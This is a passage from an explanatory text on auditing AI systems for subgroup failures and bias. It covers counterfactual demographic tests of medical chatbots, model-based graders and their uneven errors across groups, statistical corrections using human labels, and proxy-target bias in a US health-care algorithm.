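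The system also seems better at predictable failures than at surprising ones. In one test of the ten objects that best fitted each known failure, 62% were right when the hypotheses came only from the language model's general knowledge, and 21% when they came only from the photographs. Using both raised the figure to 73%.

A description written by an outside model may also fail to give the real reason for the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this by using models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then base their diagnosis only on those concepts. It changes one concept at a time to find which ones affect the wrong answers most, then clusters the errors by those concepts and uses them as the description. This ties the explanation to how the model reaches its diagnosis, but it works only for models built this way and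 can describe a group only with concepts the model has learned to predict.

Some groups may be impossible to describe in everyday words. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) points out that neural networks learn to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as those between scanners, so their embeddings may lack the information that would explain a failure. The paper instead clusters X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, which a program can calculate directly from the pixels.

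The models' AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size with the same mix of sick and healthy patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. X-rays with an unusual balance often had a much lower AUC, though sometimes a higher one. Halimi and colleagues found no obvious visual or demographic explanation, so a radiologist reading the errors might never have seen the pattern. This is one of the clearer cases where software could find a failure that inspection would miss. However, a hospital could not learn what caused the errors from the clusters alone.

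### Failures missing from the test data

Like the searches over recorded attributes, these programs cannot measure failures on cases that are missing from the test data. If a kind of scene makes up one in 10,000 of the images a detector will process in use, a random test set of 5,000 images has a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

A language model can suggest possible failures even when the data contain too few examples to confirm them. The Apple team's system suggested that detectors fail on cars largely hidden by trees, but the test photographs included too few such cars to check. Clustering could not have produced that suggestion without the examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system may also miss some failures, and they expect to need to combine automated search more closely with human reasoning.

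Reading the model's outputs on the same test set would not help, because the reader sees only the cases in that set. Someone who knows where the system will operate can still ask which cases are missing and collect them. For the detector, that would mean photographing cars behind trees.

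## Testing language models by changing who the person is

The audits described so far need data that record who belongs to each group and, usually, what the right answer was. A chatbot's conversations often include neither. An auditor can instead run a counterfactual test, which means writing a case, changing only the description of the person in it and comparing the model's answers. Economists have long tested employers this way, as in the experiment with 83,000 invented job applications mentioned earlier.

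The effect of a description *d* is

effect(*d*) = average over all cases of [answer with *d* − answer with the comparison description]

where the answer is a number, such as an urgency rating, or 1 if the model recommends a scan and 0 if it doesn't. The formula needs no ground truth. The auditor also can't run short of people from small groups, because a case about a Black transgender woman takes no longer to write than one about a white man.

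The test shows only whether the words that describe a person change the answer, not how real patients or applicants fare. Suppose a hiring tool marks down every CV with a two-year gap. Changing a man's name to a woman's doesn't change the score, so the tool passes. But if more women than men have gaps, the tool will still select fewer women, and an ordinary subgroup audit would show that difference.

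### Designing the test

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave three AI models 705 dental X-rays and asked for a diagnosis, a treatment plan and several ratings. They used a factorial design, pairing every X-ray with each combination of five races or ethnicities and two sexes. Every race therefore appears with the same X-rays and the same mix of sexes, which makes the effect of race easier to isolate than in real records, where race often goes together with income, insurance and illness.

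They also submitted two neutral versions of each case, one with race and sex marked "Not stated" and one without those fields. That makes 12 versions of each case and 705 × 12 × 3 = 25,380 assessments in total. GPT-5.4 reported a different level of confidence for 369 of the 705 X-rays depending on which neutral version it received, so an empty field may itself affect the model's answer. Comparisons between two groups are safer because the auditor subtracts the same neutral answer from both, so it cancels out.

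Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Young and Matthews (2026) measured this in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, using models that rated patients' pain and chose painkillers. When they asked Ministral 3 the same question again, its decision about strong opioids changed 17% of the time. When they also changed the patient's race or sex, the decision changed 19% of the time. An auditor who had only the second figure could easily have mistaken this randomness for bias.

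Researchers usually run each prompt several times and compare averages, because averaging tends to cancel out random changes but not a consistent bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, ran each prompt 25 times.

More runs cannot make up for having few cases, though. Answers about the same case resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of answers about different cases. With *n* answers in all, *k* per case and a correlation of *r* between answers about the same case, the effective sample size is

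*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Saravi and colleagues had 1,410 assessments per race from each model, two for each X-ray. The correlation between two assessments of the same X-ray was typically 0.47, so the 1,410 provided about as much information as 960 independent assessments. They accounted for this with a mixed-effects model, which gives each X-ray its own baseline and estimates the effect of race relative to that baseline.

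One of Young and Matthews' sets had only six cases. If a description has no effect, the chance that all six averages move in the same direction is 2/2⁶, or about 3%. No result based on six cases can be more significant than that, and 3% is not significant after correcting for the seven patient descriptions they compared with a white man. Running each prompt more times would not have changed this, so they also used 50 cases written by a clinician.

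### The Mount Sinai study

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, giving each case 32 different patient backgrounds. They collected more than 1.7 million outputs and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes changes in the models' answers between backgrounds as occasional, but they affected triage, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

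According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were more likely to send patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations, even when this wasn't clinically necessary. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models. Better prompts reduced the bias in only 67% of cases for GPT-4o.

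*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same benchmark to OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use every day. Across 100 emergency cases and 20 labels, its decisions on triage, tests and treatment were consistent, so an audit that left out mental health would have missed the disparity in screening. The tool recommended mental health screening in 9% of responses about patients with no label, 22% to 24% for patients labelled as transgender, 47% for Black transgender women, and 78% to 87% for homeless patients.

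### Small and large effects

The dental audit tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. All three changed some answers when the prompt mentioned race or sex, but every average shift in a rating was less than 0.06 of a step. The largest was in Claude's prognoses, which were 0.055 steps worse for Black patients than for white patients with the same X-rays, on a five-step scale from excellent to hopeless. If each change was a single step, that is a net change for about one patient in 18. But Claude gave Asian patients a slightly better prognosis than white patients, and GPT-5.4's prognoses showed no effect of race.

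Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, found much larger effects. In October 2025 they asked a GPT-5 model which of two patients should get a scarce service, such as an early appointment at a specialist clinic. They told it that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The patients could differ in age, gender, race, grooming, occupation, connections, public profile and donations to the institution. Four races and three values for each of the other seven attributes give 4 × 3⁷ = 8,748 patients. Gandhi and Balas paired these patients in each of seven scenarios, which made 30,618 choices.

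The table shows the estimated chance that the model picks a patient over one who differs only in the attribute named. If the attribute made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

| Patient | Competing patient | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Woman | Man | 56.8% |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 41.1% |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 32.0% |
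| Friend of the institution's leaders | No connection | 30.6% |
| High-status job | Hourly or service job | 30.5% |

The model mostly favoured groups that have faced discrimination and marked people down for signs of privilege, whereas hospitals have often favoured donors and prominent patients.

The model also chose whichever patient was listed first 76.6% of the time, so a test that always listed the white patient first would have hidden part of the racial effect. Gandhi and Balas averaged their estimates over both positions. They report the effect for Black patients as an odds ratio of 8, which would mean an 89% chance of being chosen if the model had no preference for the first patient. Because the model so often picked the first patient regardless, the actual chance was 66%.

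The main race effects in both audits have p-values below 0.001, but with tens of thousands of answers, very small effects can reach that level. The standard error of Claude's prognosis shift was 0.007, so a shift of 0.02, or one patient in 50, would have passed the study's 1% significance threshold. To judge whether an effect matters, someone has to look at its size and consequences. In the allocation audit, patients described as Indigenous instead of white won about 31 more of every 100 contests for a service. In the dental audit, about 5 or 6 patients in 100 got a rating one step worse, which may not have changed their treatment.

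Small effects can still add up. Across a million patients, a shift of 0.055 would make a net 55,000 ratings one step worse. Saravi and colleagues make a similar point about whole populations, but they did not measure whether any patient would be harmed.

The format of the allocation audit may have inflated the effects. The model couldn't call a tie, ask a doctor or suggest drawing lots, so a slight preference could decide every choice. But the model also scored each patient from 0 to 100 and gave Indigenous patients about 17 points more than white ones. That gap suggests more than a slight preference, although the model gave the scores in the same answer as the choice and may have adjusted them to match.

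An auditor can avoid arguing afterwards about whether a difference matters by setting a margin in advance, as in the certification methods described earlier. Young and Matthews treated pain ratings as equivalent if they could show that the difference was less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, and every difference in pain ratings met that standard. On the 50 clinician-written cases, every difference was within about a quarter of a point. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The results for opioids were less conclusive, because the margin had to be 16 percentage points to cover every comparison of how often the models offered one, and a difference that large could matter a great deal to patients.

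### Names and labels as stand-ins for identity

One objection to all these tests is that a word in a prompt is a poor substitute for a person's identity. Developers train chatbots to be careful about race, so a model may respond more cautiously to "a Black woman" than to a name or a turn of phrase that suggests the same identity. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* describes earlier work that found covert bias against speakers of African American English, a bias that a test using labels or names would miss. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which the choice of identity cue changed the size and direction of the apparent bias.

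A name can also affect a model's output separately from the race or sex it suggests. In Young and Matthews' audit, one model, Gemma 3, gave slightly lower pain ratings to patients with white male names than to other patients. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white male names. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name in the test, the result would have looked like an effect of race or sex.

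Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, asked seven chatbots to plan care for a five-year-old with asthma, called either Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington. When both children had the same address in Palo Alto, California, the plans for DeShawn used financial terms such as "insurance" 47% more often. The difference was highly significant when they counted each plan separately, but not significant when they averaged the 20 runs for each chatbot and version (p = 0.071). Because the study used only one name per group, even a firmer result could not have shown whether the chatbots were responding to race or to that particular name.

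A clinician could not settle this by reading the answers, because no one can tell from an answer which word in the prompt influenced it. The remedy is to try more names and other kinds of cue, which a program can do with little effort.

### Invented cases

Tests are also simpler than real use. In the dental audit, every X-ray came with the same story of a 42-year-old with private insurance and three weeks of intermittent pain. Real patients describe their problems in their own words and ask further questions, and a hospital might use several models together instead of the single one tested.

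Some tests come closer to real use. Young and Matthews describe an earlier study that gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real hospital cases and found that race and sex did not influence pain ratings or opioid recommendations. OpenAI has tried changing users' names in real chats. A clinician can point out what a written case lacks and make it more realistic. But reviewing the answers alone, whether by clinician or by automated audit, doesn't show how doctors and patients would act on them.

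### Differences with a medical reason

A good answer sometimes depends on who the patient is. Liu and colleagues also changed the child's address from Palo Alto to Indianola, a small town in Mississippi. For Liam, the share of plans mentioning travel or distance rose from 68% to 99%, and the share recommending a social worker or someone similar rose from 28% to 71%. A family far from a specialist may need that help, so Liu and colleagues did not treat the difference as bias in itself. They were more concerned that 83% of all the plans offered no practical help with access before turning to treatment.

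An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing cases in which the attribute should hardly matter. The study of Chinese models did this with complaints such as sore throats and headaches. Gandhi and Balas instead told the model that both patients would benefit equally. This rules out a medical reason for preferring one of them, but not an ethical one, since some people think scarce care should go first to the worst off. Gandhi and Balas object mainly that the model applied such a priority without stating it, so nobody could review it.

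A clinician is best placed to settle this objection. Homelessness may be a good reason for mental health screening in one case and irrelevant to a sprained ankle in another, and a doctor can tell which by reading the case and the answer together. But doctors will not always agree. Two clinicians who scored 112 of the asthma plans agreed on about 80% of the yes-or-no judgments. Clinicians also have no special authority on whether a hospital should favour disadvantaged patients, which is a question of policy.

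### Cases that are too easy

A model may treat everyone alike only because the details of the test case already determine its answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, so their ratings could not have differed by race even if the models were biased. Young and Matthews removed the patients' ratings before the main tests. Even then, about half of the configurations they ran on the clinician-written cases offered an opioid to the white man at least 95% of the time. Bias might be more likely to show in cases where the decision is close.

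*Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology* (Nantakeeratipat, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose gum disease differently depending on who the patient is. The study used ten clear cases and five with missing or conflicting information, and paired each case with 42 patient descriptions. Neither model showed a significant effect of ethnicity, age, gender, income or access to care, even in the ambiguous cases. The paper concludes that both models are neutral, but five ambiguous cases are too few to establish that. The paper also acknowledges that a non-significant result does not guarantee the absence of bias.

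A clinician can usually tell whether a case is too easy by reading it, often before anyone runs the test. For instance, few doctors would hesitate to give strong pain relief for a broken thigh bone. If the cases are too easy, the auditor can ask for ones on which reasonable doctors would disagree.

### Answers that are consistent and wrong

A model that gives everyone the same bad advice passes a counterfactual test, so finding the error requires a separate judgment of what the right advice is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied race, gender and other circumstances. The researchers detected no effect of race or gender on the tool's advice, although TechBriefly (2026) notes that the confidence intervals did not rule out clinically meaningful differences. But three physicians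 had also decided how urgent each case was, as Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) explains. By their standard, the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies.

The dental audit had no such standard for its models' recommendations, and Saravi and colleagues did not score the diagnoses for accuracy. Even so, many of Gemini's diagnoses appear to have been wrong. With race and sex marked "Not stated", Gemini gave an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis for 85% of the X-rays, while Claude did so for 3%. The experts who had annotated the X-rays marked an impacted tooth in only 36%. If the experts were right, Gemini diagnosed an impacted tooth that was not there in at least 49% of the X-rays. A dentist checking its answers for 20 X-rays could expect to find about ten such errors.

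## Using a model to grade the outputs

A dentist can check 20 X-rays, but an audit of a million chatbot answers needs a judgment on every one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that an ordinary program grades open-ended answers poorly when it compares their wording with a reference answer. The paper proposed replacing costly human raters with a language model that either scores a single answer or picks the better of two. With this method, Premise 4, that the scoring is right, depends on a second model.

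### OpenAI's study of names

In 2024 OpenAI used a model grader to test whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) calls this "first-person" fairness because it concerns the person using the chatbot, not someone the chatbot assesses for a job or a loan. The test drew on 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote between late 2023 and January 2024, covering 66 common tasks such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. Six OpenAI models answered prompts as if the user had given a particular first name, which made this a counterfactual test on real requests instead of invented cases.

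The grader, GPT-4o, read a prompt and two answers to it, one generated for a woman's name and one for a man's. It decided whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. The researchers ran each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because a grader may favour an answer for its position.

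Some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance. One user asked for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter will do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

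which is zero in this case.

At first, the researchers told the grader, GPT-4o, which group had received each answer, and it marked almost any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, even though the two judgments contradicted each other. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups, so that GPT-4o had to work out which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

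Privacy was one reason to use a model as the grader, and it would apply even if human reading were free. Manual inspection would have required showing large numbers of private chats to staff or paid raters. The researchers instead removed identifying details from the chats, had GPT-4o process them, and published only statistics and short general descriptions.

For every model except the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random chats and below 1% on every task. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. The grader's ratings of answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. Before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, the models' stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times as high, so the method can detect differences. At a rate of 0.1%, a person would have to read about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance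 of seeing one example.

### Agreement with human raters

To check the grader, Eloundou and colleagues asked paid raters to judge about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison. The pairs came from two public collections of chats, so the results may not apply exactly to the private chats.

| What the raters judged | Correlation between grader and average human rating | Grader and humans lean the same way |
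|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Stereotypes, Asian and white users | 0.75 | 68% |
| Stereotypes, Black and white users | 0.67 | 74% |
| Stereotypes, Hispanic and white users | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |

The last column means little for pairs that hardly differ, because a rating near zero can be positive or negative by chance. The correlations are also imprecise. With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.56.

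Even so, the grader's ratings are good evidence about gender but weak evidence about Hispanic users. In most areas, the grader found fewer harmful stereotypes by race than by gender. That could mean the chatbot treated races more equally, or that the grader missed stereotypes people would have noticed. Using a different model as the grader did not clearly help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reached only 0.34 on the Hispanic comparison. Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69, but did no better than GPT-4o on gender or on Black users.

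The researchers also used GPT-4o to search for patterns that nobody had specified. It read seven prompts at a time, each with its two answers, and suggested ways the answers differed. After merging duplicates, it labelled every pair for each suggested feature, and the researchers kept the features that passed a Bonferroni correction. GPT-4o judged the woman's answer to be in simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, counting ties as half.

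With 100,000 prompts, that gap is too large to be due to chance, but human raters often disagreed with the grader about which answer was simpler. For one pair, the grader was 100% certain of its choice, while 55% of people preferred the other answer. Eloundou and colleagues treat these findings as a proof of concept. The grader was responding to a consistent difference between the answers, but users might not notice it.

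Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI has since used a newer grader, GPT-5 Thinking, to score answers for five kinds of political bias, such as dismissing a user's view or covering one side more fully.

### When the grader errs more on one group

A grader that errs equally often on every group makes differences between groups harder to detect, but one that errs more often on one group can also create a false gap or hide a real one. Suppose a chatbot answers 5% of questions wrongly for each of two groups. The grader reads each question with its answer and never flags a correct answer. But group B writes in a dialect that the grader handles less well, so it catches 90% of the wrong answers for group A and only 60% for group B. The audit would then report error rates of about 4.5% for group A and 3% for group B, even though the true rates are equal.

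| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of failures the grader catches | 90% | 60% |
| Reported failure rate | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Share of all answers graded correctly | 99.5% | 98.0% |

Suppose a chatbot fails groups A and B equally often, 5% of the time, but the model grading its answers catches 90% of the failures in group A and only 60% in group B. The audit would report failure rates of 4.5% and 3%, so the chatbot would appear to fail group A one and a half times as often. More data would make this false gap more likely to be statistically significant, and about 2,500 answers from each group are enough to detect a gap of this size with 80% power. If the chatbot really failed group B 7.5% of the time, the grader would report 4.5% for both groups, and the audit would pass a model that serves group B worse.

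The usual check would probably miss the problem. The grader grades nearly 99% of the answers correctly overall. If people relabelled 100 answers from each group, they would find about five failures in each. The grader would have caught four or five of those in group A and three in group B, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Graders respond to dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models short texts in two versions with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. Eighteen of the 19 labelled the dialect version toxic more often, by nine percentage points on average. All 19 labelled it professional less often, by 77 points on average. Törnberg wrote only 35 pairs of texts, by applying known features of the dialect, so the exact sizes of these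 differences may not hold for real writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used texts by people who write in the dialect. Sentiment labels differed between the original and a standard English version for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the test.

An auditor can run a counterfactual test on the grader itself without human labels, but the result depends on the cue used to signal the group, as it does for chatbots. When Törnberg signalled race by name, every model rated Black people as more hireable than white people, by three points on average, but when dialect was the cue, every model rated them as less hireable, by 31 points on average. A test using only names would have suggested that the graders favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check.

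Spelling and punctuation can also affect a model's grades. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,822 chatbot answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two workers lacked stamina. Four graders decided whether each answer favoured one person or neither, then graded again after the researchers added typos, informal spellings or missing punctuation. With a realistic amount of this noise, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on about 2% of the answers, and Llama 3.1 8B on 4% to 12%.

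In some conditions, up to 120 verdicts changed from neutral to biased for every one that changed from biased to neutral, although the imbalance was smaller in the more reliable graders. Ryu and colleagues measured whether verdicts were stable, not whether they were correct. Still, 2% is larger than many of the failure rates an audit tries to measure. If one group's texts contain more typos, the grader may also report more bias in them.

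### Correcting a grader with human labels

People can correct the grader without labelling everything. The method, called prediction-powered inference, comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The grader scores a large random sample of *N* outputs. People and the grader both score a separate random sample of *n*. If *g* is 1 when the grader marks an output as a failure and *y* is 1 when a person does, the estimated failure rate is

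(1/*N*) × Σ *g*ᵢ + (1/*n*) × Σ (*y*ⱼ − *g*ⱼ)

The first term is the failure rate according to the grader. The second is the grader's average error, measured on the outputs that people also labelled. If the grader misses failures, the second term is positive and raises the estimate to correct for them. This works however bad the grader is and whatever the reason, because the method makes no assumptions about how the grader grades outputs. A better grader gives a narrower confidence interval.

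Here is the correction for the two groups above. In each group, the grader alone scores 10,000 answers, and another 1,000 are scored by the grader and labelled by people. The counts are what an average sample would give.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate reported by the grader | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Failures people find in 1,000 answers | 50 | 50 |
| Failures the grader finds in the same 1,000 | 45 | 30 |
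| Correction, in percentage points | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Corrected failure rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 95% margin of error, in points | ±0.6 | ±0.9 |
| Margin using the human labels alone | ±1.4 | ±1.4 |

The false gap disappears, and the estimates are more precise than those from 1,000 human labels alone. But the auditor has to calculate the correction separately for each group. A single correction for everyone would add 1.25 points to both rates, giving 5.75% and 4.25%, and the false gap would remain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also warns that estimates go wrong when a grader is more accurate on some parts of the data than on others, and it offers a version of its method that allows for this.

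If the grader is poor enough, the correction adds more noise than the grader removes, and the interval becomes wider than it would be with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the grader's scores a weight λ, chosen from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

(λ/*N*) × Σ *g*ᵢ + (1/*n*) × Σ (*y*ⱼ − λ*g*ⱼ)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, but only relative to the human labels. If the raters misjudge one group's language, the corrected figure will include their error.

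### How many human labels a grader can save

The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's scores and the correct ones. However many outputs the grader scores, *n* human labels can give at most the precision of *n*/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the grader. In the example, that is a factor of about 9.5 for group A but only 2.4 for group B. The group with the lower correlation therefore needs more human labels for the same precision.

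*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can beat this bound. It also proves that ρ² is at most one half when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, so such a grader can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

The proof assumes that people and the grader give pass-or-fail scores, that people label a random sample, and that the method uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts. It also assumes that the grader is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model passes.

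To see why the limit is so low, suppose a model fails on 5% of its outputs and the grader misjudges 5% of all outputs. The most useful such grader catches every failure, so all its mistakes are false alarms. It flags 10% of outputs, and half of those flags are wrong. The saving is at most a factor of 1.9, and it is smaller if the grader misses some failures.

The limit is hard to avoid when failures are rare. If a model fails on one output in 1,000, the limit applies unless the grader is right more than 99.9% of the time. Better graders may not help, because the models they grade are improving too.

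In tests on a multiple-choice exam and a set of chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that pass-or-fail graders almost always reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two, and often by much less. The exception was when strong models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader express uncertainty helped somewhat, but the reduction stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B graded a stronger model.

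The limit is looser when grading an output is easier than producing it. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the largest possible saving rises to a factor of four. Checking whether a CV summary mentions a dismissal that isn't in the CV may be easier than writing the summary, since the grader only has to compare the two texts.

Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement with people does not guarantee a small bias. A grader that agrees with the correct scores on 98% of outputs can still produce a failure rate that is two points too high or too low. Two groups with the same true rate could therefore appear four points apart if the errors run in opposite directions.

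Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same reasoning into a way of planning a study. Researchers often compare a grader with experts on whatever outputs are handy, declare the agreement good enough, and then discard the expert ratings. Kim instead keeps the human ratings as the quantity to be estimated and uses the grader to fill in the rest. If a study without a grader would need *n*\* human ratings, the grader scores *N* outputs, and people review a random share π of them, then the same precision requires

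1/*n*\* = (1/*N*) × [1 + (1 − π)/π × (1 − *R*²)]

where *R*² measures how well the grader's scores predict the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the result for a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings.

| *R*² | Human ratings needed if the grader scores 2,000 outputs | Minimum, however many it scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 100 |
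| 0.3 | 144 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 182 | 180 |

The row for 0.5 is the best case under Dorner and colleagues' limit. Even a mediocre grader saves some work, but having it score more than a few thousand outputs saves almost no additional work.

*R*² can vary widely within one study. Kim cites a study of empathy in conversation in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kim therefore suggests that people review more cases where the grader predicts human ratings poorly. In Kim's examples, this reduces the number of human ratings needed to estimate an overall average by at most 13%.

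A subgroup audit still needs many human labels, because each group needs its own estimate. By the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 2% error rate takes 586 cases from each group. A grader at the limit would halve that number, but people would still have to label at least 293 cases in each group, or nearly 59,000 for 200 groups.

Kim's plan also needs a pilot study to estimate *R*². If the pilot overestimates *R*², the main study will have too few human ratings. The method treats human ratings as correct, which Kim calls a pragmatic choice in medicine, where experts often disagree.

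### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given rule. User reports are a poor guide to that share because many people do not report the violating posts they see, in some cases because they were looking for them.

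1. **Sample.** Each day a program draws posts at random, giving a higher chance to posts with many views and to those that another model scores as risky. This raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.
2. **Label.** A language model that can read images and text compares each post with a policy description that specialists have reviewed. It returns a verdict and a short reason.
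3. **Reweight.** The program counts each post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If its risk score made a post ten times as likely to be drawn, it counts a tenth as much. The risk score therefore affects how precise the estimate is but does not bias it.
4. **Check.** Before launch, the labeller has to reach a minimum standard on posts that specialists have labelled. Afterwards, people review a random part of each day's sample, and the team repeats the specialist test from time to time.

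Labelling with the model takes about a fifteenth of the time that human review took and costs less than a tenth as much. On posts labelled by specialists, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of Pinterest's human reviewers'. Studies that used to run monthly or quarterly now run daily, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels per policy area. The system can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's average rate from one week to the next, and it alerts staff to large changes. The same sample also gives separate rates by the viewer's country, the post's age and the part of the site.

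People still write the policy, approve the instructions, label the test posts and check a sample every day, but they no longer read most of the posts, which also spares them from viewing large amounts of harmful material. Dobi and colleagues found that day-to-day swings in the figures often came from borderline cases and changes in topic, not from too small a sample. More machine labels do not fix unclear cases, so the team has to revise the instructions and have people check them.

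The reweighting corrects for how the program chose the posts, not for wrong labels. As with human reviewers, false alarms can swamp the true cases when violations are rare. Suppose 0.5% of views go to violating posts, and the labeller catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will report a rate of about 1.4%, nearly three times the true figure. If *r* is the share of violations it catches and *f* the share of harmless views it flags, the correction is

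true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

which brings 1.445% back to 0.5%. Dobi and colleagues treat this step as optional. In practice they prefer to keep the main figure simple and watch *r* and *f* for changes.

That is reasonable for following one rate over time, as long as the labeller's errors stay constant. It is riskier for comparing countries. If the labeller wrongly flags 1% of harmless views in one language and 2% in another, two countries with the same true rate of 0.5% will show 1.4% and 2.4%. Dobi and colleagues report the labeller's accuracy overall, not by country. Pinterest's daily human checks could reveal such a difference if enough of them come from each country.

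## Failures that the chosen measure does not register

Human labels can correct a grader only if people label the right thing. Premise 4 also requires the measure to capture what people care about. If it does not, an audit can compute the measure accurately for every group and still report no problems.

### Cost in place of illness

The best-known example is an algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

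The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the care programme and asked doctors to consider everyone else above the 55th percentile. The programme was meant to address the need for care, but the algorithm predicted cost as a measurable substitute, known as a proxy target.

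An auditor can test whether the score is calibrated by comparing what happened to Black and white patients with equal scores. The result depends on which outcome the auditor compares.

| Outcome compared at equal scores | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

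The algorithm passes an audit based on cost but fails one based on illness because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose a year of care costs $3,000 per chronic condition for white patients and $2,400 for Black patients. An accurate prediction of $12,000 then corresponds to a white patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five. In the real data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions.

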